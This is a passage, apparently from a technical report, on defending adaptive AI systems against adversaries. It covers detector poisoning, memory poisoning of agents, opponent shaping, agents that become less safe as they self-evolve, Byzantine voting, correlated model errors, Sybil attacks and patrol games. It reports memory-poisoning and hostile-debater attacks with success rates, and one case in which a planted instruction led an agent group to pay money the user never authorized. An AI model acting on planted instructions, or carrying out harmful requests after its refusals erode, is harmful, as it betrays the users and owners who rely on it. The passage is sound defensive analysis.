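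*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved the general version for detectors that measure how far a new input lies from the average of past ones. An attacker who supplies a share s of the inputs can move the average by an expected distance of at most s/(1 − s) times the detector's tolerance (10 in the example). This holds only while the detector keeps learning from normal inputs. If the detector also rejects values more than 10 below its average, it will reject the normal value of 100 and stop learning from it once the average passes 110. Nothing then pulls the average back, so an attacker with more than half the inputs could move it as far as they liked.

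Real attacks may not need to move the average far. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 classes of web exploit against a detector trained on recorded web requests. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside what the detector accepted, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. For one exploit, the theory predicted a minimum of 15.2 per cent, and a simulated attack failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16. Generating even 5 per cent of the traffic could be difficult on a busy site but would be easy on a quiet one.

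One defence, from robust statistics, is to replace the average with a measure that extreme values affect less. Suppose normal values are spread evenly between 95 and 105, the attacker supplies a fifth of the inputs, and the detector uses the median of a long run of recent values. The median settles at 101.25, whereas the average would settle at 102.5. The attacker gains nothing by sending more extreme values, because the median depends only on how many values lie above it. But the median protects the detector only while the attacker supplies less than half the inputs.

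### Poisoned training and poisoned memory

Behzadan and Munir's attack, mentioned earlier, targeted a program that was still learning to play Pong by trial and error, using the screen images and the score. The attacker could alter the images but not the score or the program's weights. The attacker first trained a second program to lose. For each image, the attacker looked up the losing program's move, changed some pixels so that a replica of the learner would choose that move, and sent the altered image to the real learner. The learner's results soon fell below those of a program that learned without interference, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

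However, the attacker was still altering the images while the researchers measured the losses, so the program may have learned bad habits or may simply have been misled by each new image. Letting it play with unaltered images afterwards would have distinguished between these explanations. The attacker also controlled every image the program saw, which few real attackers could do.

Tests of agent memory make this separation, because they measure behaviour in later sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues added one malicious message to something an agent read during its first task, then gave the agent more tasks without interfering again. They tried five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna and had another model refine the message for each system. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

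| Memory system | Original message | Refined message | Mixed tasks, after 50 or so harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5.3% |

The setting in the last column was harder for the attacker because the tasks came from four different areas of work and the memory already held a long history. The history alone made a large difference to Letta, which had followed the message in about 15 per cent of mixed tasks without that history. Harmless entries compete with the poisoned one for the agent's attention, so tests on an empty memory probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been working for months. A low rate per task can still add up over a run. Agents using Memora followed the message in only 5.3 per cent of tasks, but at least once in 45 per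 cent of runs.

The poison also spread within the memory. An agent that acted on the message sometimes recorded what it had done, which created new poisoned entries that would have remained even if the original message had been deleted. With refined messages, agents retrieved these new entries in 37 to 63 per cent of the later tasks in which they retrieved any poison.

In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved poisoned memories for 90 to 95 per cent of later questions related to the attacker's goal, but for only 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones. An owner who checks an agent with general questions could easily miss the poisoning.

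Some published success rates are much higher. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoned memories moved 55 to 67 per cent of responses towards the attacker's target across ten agents without defences. The same agents answered 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly when their memories were clean, so being good at the tasks gave little protection. Poison from tools or other agents worked better than poison from users. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, which planted its entries over 95 per cent of the time, was tested largely in idealised conditions.

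### Shaping an opponent

An attacker can also steer a learner just by playing against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player scores −3. Ordinary learning programs treat the other player as a fixed part of their surroundings, and when two such programs play repeatedly, both usually end up defecting.

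Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained a program to take advantage of such a learner. After each round of the opponent's learning, the program chose its next strategy, aiming for the best total score over 100 rounds. It could therefore accept a poor result in one round if that changed the opponent's strategy in a way that helped the program later. The program could see the opponent's current strategy but did not need to know how the opponent learned. The program's average score was −0.51, and the opponent's was −2.14.

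The learner would have done better by always defecting instead of learning, because a player who always defects never scores below −2. The shaper found a known strategy called extortion, which ties the two scores together so that the learner can improve its own score only by improving the shaper's by more. Cooperating is then in the learner's interest, even though the shaper gets most of the benefit.

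Language models can also learn to steer an opponent's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of models on repeated games. One model updated its weights after every 20 moves, while the other, the shaper, updated only after watching five of these updates. The shaper steered its opponent into exploitable play in three competitive games, and the effect remained over another 100 games after training stopped. These models had only two billion parameters and chose between two moves, and the opponents learned by changing their weights. It's unclear how well shaping would work on a deployed agent that adapts only through its memory.

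Shaping can also help both sides. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that, in a more complicated game with similar incentives, Lu's program guided an ordinary learner towards cooperation. Two shapers that trained against each other also learned to cooperate, though it is harder to say what happens in general when both sides adapt.

### Self-improvement that makes agents less safe

An agent can become less safe through ordinary experience. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models store lessons from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became more likely to carry out these requests, although their weights never changed. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o. Adding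 instructions of the same length instead of the lessons left the original rates almost unchanged, so longer prompts don't explain the rise.

Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that the lessons describe how to get things done and seldom when to refuse. Their case studies mostly support this, but they also show that some of the rise came from the agent becoming more competent. In household tasks, 18 to 39 per cent of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, came from lessons that corrected the format of the agent's output. Formatting mistakes had previously stopped the agent from carrying out these harmful requests.

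Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made agents refuse more legitimate tasks. Without the stored refusals, safety didn't recover with more experience, even in runs of over 800 steps.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports larger declines. A coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had any stored experience. After three rounds of summarising what had worked on ordinary software problems, it refused 54.4 per cent, and its rate of successfully producing the harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Instructing the agent to treat memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to only 66.9 per cent.

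Changes to how agents work together had a similar effect. In another experiment, an automated search rearranged the steps by which a system wrote code, keeping whatever scored best on harmless programming problems. The winning arrangement made three attempts and then chose one. The share of harmful requests that the system refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

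Safety can also collapse suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved stably until round 60, when it began giving unsafe answers, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Nobody was attacking the agent, but a customer who wanted free refunds could have supplied both the request and the rating.

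Attackers can steer an agent more directly if it collects tools from the internet. Researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69 per cent of the time. A malicious tool that the agent accepts remains available for every later task.

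### Why not freeze the system?

An owner can prevent new poisoning by stopping the system from learning, which would also have helped the learner in the prisoner's dilemma. But the owner has to freeze everything that adapts, including memory. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had fixed weights throughout, and their memories were the problem. Freezing also preserves whatever the system has already learned. In the web tests described above, the memory was frozen before the harmful requests began, and the agents were still less safe than they had been without memory.

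A frozen system can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. Suppose the detector from the earlier example keeps using an average of 100 after normal values fall to 60. An attacker can now send 109, which is 49 above normal, without being flagged. A detector that had kept learning would flag anything above 70. If normal values instead rise to 115, the frozen detector flags all of them, and its owner will probably start ignoring the alarms or switch it off. The same problem arises when regulators approve only a fixed version of a product.

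Freezing a system so that it stops learning doesn't stop attackers from adapting. They can keep testing the fixed system until an attack works, then reuse that attack. Freezing has drawbacks even without an attacker, as Norman and Koehler's simulation of an approved-software policy showed.

A less drastic option is to keep learning but never discard old data, so that each new input counts for less. If the detector averaged all its past values, starting with ten of them, an attacker with full control would need roughly 1,500 inputs instead of 50 to reach 150. Kloft and Laskov object that this defeats the purpose of learning, because the detector becomes equally slow to follow genuine changes.

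### Slower learning, rollback and vetted updates

Limiting the learning rate involves the same trade-off. If the average moves a hundredth of the way to each new value instead of a tenth, the attacker needs 500 steps to reach 150, which gives the owner more time to notice. But the detector can then follow a genuine rise of only 0.1 per step without false alarms, down from 1. In both cases, this is also the fastest an attacker can move the average. If the attacker supplies a fifth of the inputs, the average still levels off at 102.5, but later. The limit should also apply per day and not just per input, since an attacker may be able to send inputs faster.

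Rollback means returning to an earlier version, and it works only if the owner still has one from before the attack. Suppose the owner of the original detector saves a copy every 20 steps and keeps the latest two. If the owner discovers the attack at step 50, the saved copies have averages of 120 and 140, and both are poisoned. Checking each copy against the previous one doesn't help much, because a rule that allows changes of up to 25 would pass both. The owner should also compare new versions with a fixed, trusted one and have someone investigate when the total change gets large, although some of those investigations will find that the world really has changed.

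An owner can also vet updates before applying them. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for a day, and measuring how often the updated detector would wrongly flag normal traffic. If the rate is too high, the owner reloads a safe version and pauses learning. This catches attacks that move the detector far enough to disrupt normal use, but the simulated attack that made up 16 per cent of the traffic succeeded despite a false-alarm limit of 0.5 per cent. An attacker might also deliberately cause false alarms to stop the detector from learning.

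For agents, the vetting has to measure safety as well as performance, since the search that chose the less safe coding arrangement was also a form of vetting. Memory is especially hard to vet. As Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise it, *MemPoison* shows that filters can admit entries that become harmful only when an agent retrieves them together. The agents in Zhao's experiments retrieved three entries at a time. If a memory already holds 1,000 entries, a new one could be retrieved with any of 499,500 pairs, too many for the owner to test.

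## Group decisions when some members are faulty or hostile

An owner who doesn't trust a single agent to vet an update can ask five agents and follow the majority. This is safer only if few of the five are hostile and the honest ones rarely make the same mistake. Fault-tolerance theory gives exact limits on how many hostile members a group can tolerate. It is less useful for shared mistakes, which are common among language models.

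### Three generals and one traitor

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a member may behave arbitrarily, including telling different lies to different members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

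If a commander and two lieutenants exchange unsigned messages and one of the three is a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander's order was "retreat". A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders.

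A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order it received. It then has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

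In general, a group of n members can tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. If a group of 3f could tolerate f traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of that group and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The minimum is the same even if members need only agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of one another. The method also needs many messages to relay one order: 9 among four generals, 156 among seven with up to two traitors, and 3,609 among ten with up to three.

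Signatures make the problem easier because a lieutenant can't invent an order that a loyal commander never signed. If the lieutenants compare messages and find two conflicting orders signed by the commander, they know the commander is a traitor and can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. With signatures, three generals can tolerate one traitor, and loyal generals can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. A majority vote still needs more honest members than hostile ones, so a group with f hostile members needs at least 2f + 1 members in total. Lamport gives the same figure for signed messages in a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

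### Agreeing on a falsehood

These guarantees mean that members use the same information, but not that the information is true. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty input device supplies a meaningless value, their method ensures only that every processor uses that same value. Five agents could follow the protocol perfectly and still agree to pay a forged invoice.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" argues that a few traitors can't force a bad decision in a vote. They can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither choice could be called bad. That is reasonable for a judgement call, such as whether to attack a city, but not for a factual question, such as whether an invoice is forged, because one answer is wrong even when the honest members are almost evenly divided.

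*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language-model agents, mainly because the agents' outputs vary unpredictably and the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. The first reason seems overstated. Two honest agents may well answer the same question differently, whereas classical voting assumes that working computers given the same input produce the same output. But ordinary software can still run the agreement protocol, treat each agent's answer as an input, and ensure that every member counts the same answers. The spread of an attack is a more serious objection, because there is then no fixed limit f on the number of faulty members.

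### What independence is worth

Suppose five members answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each honest member is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and hostile members always vote for the wrong answer.

| Members | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Five honest, independent errors | 0.86% |
| Five honest, identical errors | 10% |
| One hostile, four honest with independent errors | 5.2% |
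| Two hostile, three honest with independent errors | 27.1% |
| Two hostile, three honest with identical errors | 10% |
| Three hostile, two honest | 100% |

Five honest members with independent errors fail only when at least three of them are wrong at once:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If two members are hostile, one mistake by an honest member makes the group fail. All three honest members are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, so the group fails 27.1 per cent of the time. The owner would do better to ask one honest member alone, who is wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

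When an attacker controls two of five copies that decide by majority vote, the other three must all be right to outvote them. Identical errors help here, because three copies that always agree have one chance to go wrong instead of three. But copies also tend to share weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise two of them can probably compromise all five.

In real groups, members' errors are usually partly correlated. Suppose each member is wrong on 10 per cent of questions. Of all questions, 5 per cent mislead every member, and the remaining errors are independent. Five honest members then reach a wrong majority 5.1 per cent of the time, about six times as often as they would if all their errors were independent. Adding members can't bring that rate below 5 per cent.

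### How independent language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related, so an owner who chose them for variety would have had no warning.

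Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k members' errors have an average correlation of r, the estimate is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent, while a panel of nine independent judges was predicted to be right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

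These figures may overstate how serious the panel's errors are. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings.

Similar results come from tasks with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote cannot identify which one. Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

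Even in a very large group, every model can fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A vote among those models could therefore be right on at most 94.8 per cent of the problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3 per cent, so an owner who compares models only in pairs may underestimate how often they all fail. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading could account for some of them.

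### Debate with a hostile member

Instead of just voting, members can debate by reading one another's answers and reasons before giving a final answer. Honest groups gain modestly from this. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), going from two debaters to six raised accuracy on maths problems from 53.4 to 56.6 per cent, while extra rounds of debate added little. But Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate sometimes lowered accuracy, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with their peers.

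In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put hostile members into debates among five agents running GPT-4o. After one round of debate, an orchestrator read all the answers and gave the final one. The table shows how often the attack changed a final answer from right to wrong.

| Hostile members | All push the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
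| 2 of 5 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Three members pushing the same answer would always win a simple vote, but the orchestrator did better because it could weigh the evidence. In one case, it sided with the two agents whose sources were genuine over the three that had read forged documents naming the wrong person. With newer models, three colluding members succeeded less often, 6.9 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 3.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small, as 28.3 per cent is 15 of 53 tasks and 3.3 per cent is 2 of 61.

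The orchestrator is also a hub, and an attacker who controlled it succeeded every time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes an existing system, Trusted MultiLLMN, that rotates the leader role and judges answers by quality. Rotation limits how long one compromised leader can do damage, but the judges may share the errors of the models they judge. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

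Honest debaters in *MADBench* seldom adopted the attacker's answer. At most 3.3 per cent of those that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. But they could lose confidence in the right answer. In one debate, two honest agents began with the right film title but ended by calling the question inconclusive or ambiguous, and the orchestrator then chose the colluders' answer.

Debate was more dangerous when agents could act. In another test, the user had asked only for a change of address, but a planted instruction led the agents to a file containing an instruction to make a payment. An agent working alone read the file and didn't pay. In the group, two of the five agents recommended paying at first, all five recommended it after the debate, and the orchestrator sent the money. So a group that resists false answers may still agree on an unauthorised action.

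### Agents that can't agree on a number

Agents may also fail to agree at all. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. With no hostile members, only 41.6 per cent of runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6 per cent for groups of four and 33.3 per cent for groups of sixteen. Warning the larger of the two models tested that hostile agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although the groups contained none.

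The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. The group succeeded even less often, mostly because it ran out of time, and it seldom settled on an invalid number. That may reflect the hostile agents' instructions more than the group's resistance to manipulation, since they were told to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number. The models were also small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

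Owners can avoid much of this trouble by leaving the agreement step to ordinary software. When all the agents are honest, a rule such as "take the lowest starting number" succeeds every time.

### Who counts as a member

A limit such as "secure if fewer than a third of members are hostile" is useful only if an attacker can't easily add members. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members. Suppose a group with 100 honest agents relies on the 3f + 1 rule. It can tolerate 49 hostile members, so an attacker who registers 50 agents breaks the guarantee without compromising any honest agent.

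Douceur generalised this in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If a system tolerates a fraction φ of hostile identities, and each hostile participant can present g identities, the system tolerates only a fraction φ/g of hostile participants. If φ is one third and g is 50, it tolerates at most one hostile participant in 150.

The group could require every identity to solve a difficult computing puzzle at the same time, but an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as 50 members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can use one machine to pass any number of them. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because once an attacker has enough fake members to admit one newcomer, they can admit as many as they like. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority,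 except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

AI agents make this worse because starting another copy takes little effort and can be legitimate. An honest owner may run 50 copies of one agent, but their votes are far from 50 independent opinions. The fraction of hostile members can also change during a task if agents create new agents.

One remedy is to give each owner one vote, instead of each agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified legal entity, which would make new identities harder to create. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that checking whether each participant has only one identity usually takes manual or in-person work, and that the authority doing the checking must also find and cancel stolen identities. An attacker could still register several companies, or compromise an agent that already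 has a valid identity.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes identity registries and reputation systems for agents on the open internet as largely immature. Even group members with separate, verified owners may coordinate in ways that no observer can tell apart from ordinary conversation.

### Varied models, trust scores and outside checks

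Using different models seems an obvious way to avoid shared errors. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, using three-agent debates on hard maths problems. They measured how often at least one honest member ended up wrong on problems that every honest member had initially got right.

| Members | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
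| Three honest copies | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| Two honest copies and a hostile one | 30.8% | 9.1% |
| One honest copy, a hostile one and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Bringing in an honest agent that ran a different model, gpt-oss-120b, more than made up for the harm done by the hostile member. But gpt-oss-120b is probably better at maths than the models it joined, and its own answers count towards the honest members' accuracy, so variety may not explain all of the gain. Replacing one of three honest Llama agents with a hostile gpt-oss-120b lowered the honest members' final accuracy from 42 to 22 per cent.

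Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help separate variety from ability. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each have a 10 per cent error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance of a shared error is 4.2 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that chance to 3.3 per cent. Halving one checker's error rate instead lowers it to 2.9 per cent.

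The researchers measured that same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They used simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of classifier they rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family. The case for using different models is stronger against attacks tuned to a particular model, because the attacker may have to find a new attack for each one. However, Reid and colleagues warn that on the open internet no owner can verify which models other people's agents use.

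Owners can also give more weight to members with good records. But an attacker can earn trust and then use it to lie, as the tests with stubborn agents showed. If shared reputation scores come from agents' reports about one another, colluding agents can also praise each other. Weighting cannot create independent opinions either. The established weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

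An outside check compares the decision with something other than the members' opinions, for example by running the code they wrote or asking the supplier about an invoice. If five identical agents are wrong in 10 per cent of decisions and the check catches four-fifths of those mistakes, only 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and uncaught. The check has to get its information by a separate route, because one that reads the same forged record as the agents will miss the forgery too.

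Without such a source, the owner can look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, the owner can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. In tests of models' written answers, this exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the data. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A hostile member can also lie consistently, so this check is better at finding honest mistakes than attackers.

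## Placing defences against an attacker who can observe them

An owner who can't check every decision has to choose which ones to check, and an attacker who learns how the owner chooses will target the others. Airport police, coast guards and park rangers have the same problem with patrols, and since 2007 some of them have used game theory to plan them.

### One guard and two targets

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other observes it before responding. In a Stackelberg security game, the first player is a defender with too few guards to cover every target, and the second is an attacker who chooses which target to hit. The earlier game with two memory stores was simultaneous, so neither player saw the other's strategy before moving.

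Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. The defender loses 10 if the first target is hit and 4 if the second is hit. An attack on a guarded target fails. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. If the guard always protects the first target, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 4.

The defender can instead commit to guarding the first target with probability p. The attacker then gains 10(1 − p) on average by hitting the first target and 4p by hitting the second. The two gains are equal when p is 10/14, or about 71 per cent.

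| Chance of guarding the first target | Expected loss if the attacker hits the first | Expected loss if the attacker hits the second | Loss against an attacker who knows the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Choosing which target to guard by tossing a coin is worse than being completely predictable, so randomness helps only if the defender guards the more valuable target more often. The defender should also leave some targets unguarded, such as a third target worth 2, because the attacker can already gain 2.86 by attacking elsewhere.

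The attacker may know the probabilities but must not see where the guard is standing. An attacker who could see the guard would always hit the other target, and a defender using the 71 per cent mix would lose 5.71 on average. The defender would do better to leave the guard at the first target permanently.

### Commitment as a deterrent

In a two-player zero-sum game like this one, the Stackelberg strategy is the same as the Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender gains nothing by committing first. Committing first can help when the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. The next example adapts one from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014).

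An owner gets a payoff of 3 from a supplier who does honest work and 1 from a supplier who cheats. Checking the work lowers the owner's payoff by 1 and doesn't undo the damage from cheating. The supplier gains 1 by cheating unnoticed, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 for honest work.

If the two move simultaneously, the owner never checks, because checking lowers the owner's payoff by 1 whatever the supplier does. The supplier therefore cheats, and the owner gets 1. If the owner instead commits to checking half of all jobs, the supplier gains nothing on average by cheating. If the supplier is then honest, the owner gets an average of 3 − 1/2 = 2.5.

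If the owner checks exactly half of the jobs, the supplier is indifferent between honesty and cheating. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) describes two conventions for such ties. The "strong" convention assumes that the follower, here the supplier, chooses the option that is better for the leader, and the "weak" convention assumes that it chooses the worse one. The owner needs neither assumption if it checks 51 per cent of jobs, which lowers its payoff only to 2.49.

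The harder problem is making the owner's commitment to checking credible, because once the supplier is honest, every check wastes money and the owner is tempted to stop. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) sets out the usual reply, which is that a defender can build a reputation for a particular mix of actions because an attacker can watch for some time before acting. This doesn't work on an attacker who strikes without watching first.

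### Solving larger games

In general, each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the defender covers it and one for each if not. The defender chooses the probability of covering each target, and the attacker then hits the target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker. The coverage probabilities are awkward to optimise directly because a small change in them can make the attacker switch targets.

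In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm got round this by considering each of the attacker's possible actions separately. For each action, they find the defender's best mix among those that make that action a best response for the attacker. Each of these problems is a linear program, in which the goal and the limits are weighted sums, so computers can solve it quickly. The defender then uses whichever of these mixes gives the defender the best result.

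The supplier example needs two linear programs. Let q be the chance of a check. To get honest work, the owner maximises 3 − q with q at least 1/2, which gives 2.5 when q is 1/2. If the owner accepts cheating, they maximise 1 − q with q at most 1/2, which gives 1 when q is zero. The owner therefore checks half the time and gets honest work. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, later showed how to merge the separate programs into one.

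The method becomes impractical when the defender faces many types of attacker. A thief and a saboteur may respond differently to the same patrols, so the defender has to consider every combination of responses. With 10 targets and 8 types, there are 100 million combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless P equals NP. Specialised algorithms can still solve many practical cases. Modelling several defenders with separate interests would require a different kind of game.

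### Patrols at an airport, a port and wildlife parks

Deterred attacks are hard to count because nobody records them. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) adds that serious attacks are rare, much of the data is secret, and switching a security system off on some days to see what happens would be impractical and possibly unethical. Researchers have therefore had to measure other things.

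Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and patrols with sniffer dogs. They had previously run one checkpoint a day and moved it around in a fixed order that an observant attacker could learn. Taylor and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with hand-made schedules and with uniformly random ones, which treat all targets alike. In their calculations, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six on a uniformly random one. But those calculations assume that attackers behave as the game-theoretic model predicts.

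To test that assumption, the researchers paid people to play a pirates-and-treasure game that represented an attack on a terminal. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones whether the players could observe the defence fully, partly or not at all. The results are evidence about how people respond to patrols, although the players weren't real attackers.

The arrest record is weaker evidence. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, which led to five arrests. We have no earlier figure to compare this with, and the police had also started running several checkpoints at once because their budget had grown. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, and having a gun in a car is weak evidence of planning an attack on an airport.

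The US Coast Guard has used a similar system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (*PROTECT*, 2012) compared patrol records from before and after its introduction. The earlier patrols were concentrated on one day of the week and sparse on another, and more valuable areas didn't consistently get more visits. The new patrols largely corrected both faults. The comparison shows that patrols became less predictable, but it doesn't show whether the port became safer.

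A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity, after a period with no documented reports. But the crews had received better guidance on how to patrol as well as new schedules, so either change could explain the difference. More reports could also mean better detection, fuller records or more crime.

Poaching is easier to study because poachers leave snares behind. PAWS, a system for park rangers, predicts which parts of a park poachers will use and then plans patrols. In its first test, in Uganda, rangers searched two areas they had seldom patrolled and found three sets of snares in a month. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), this was a better result than in 91 per cent of earlier months. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

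A second test lasted eight months and covered 27 areas. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in areas PAWS had rated high-threat as in those rated low-threat. Xu and colleagues then ran tests in another Ugandan park and in a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary, where rangers removed over 1,000 snares in a month.

These tests compared high-risk areas with lower-risk ones, so they support the predictions but don't test the game. Testing the game would require comparing parks that used its patrol plans with similar parks that didn't. The count of snares is also incomplete, because rangers miss well-hidden ones and find more when they search harder. Poachers might also respond to the new patrols by setting their snares elsewhere.

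### When the attacker isn't watching

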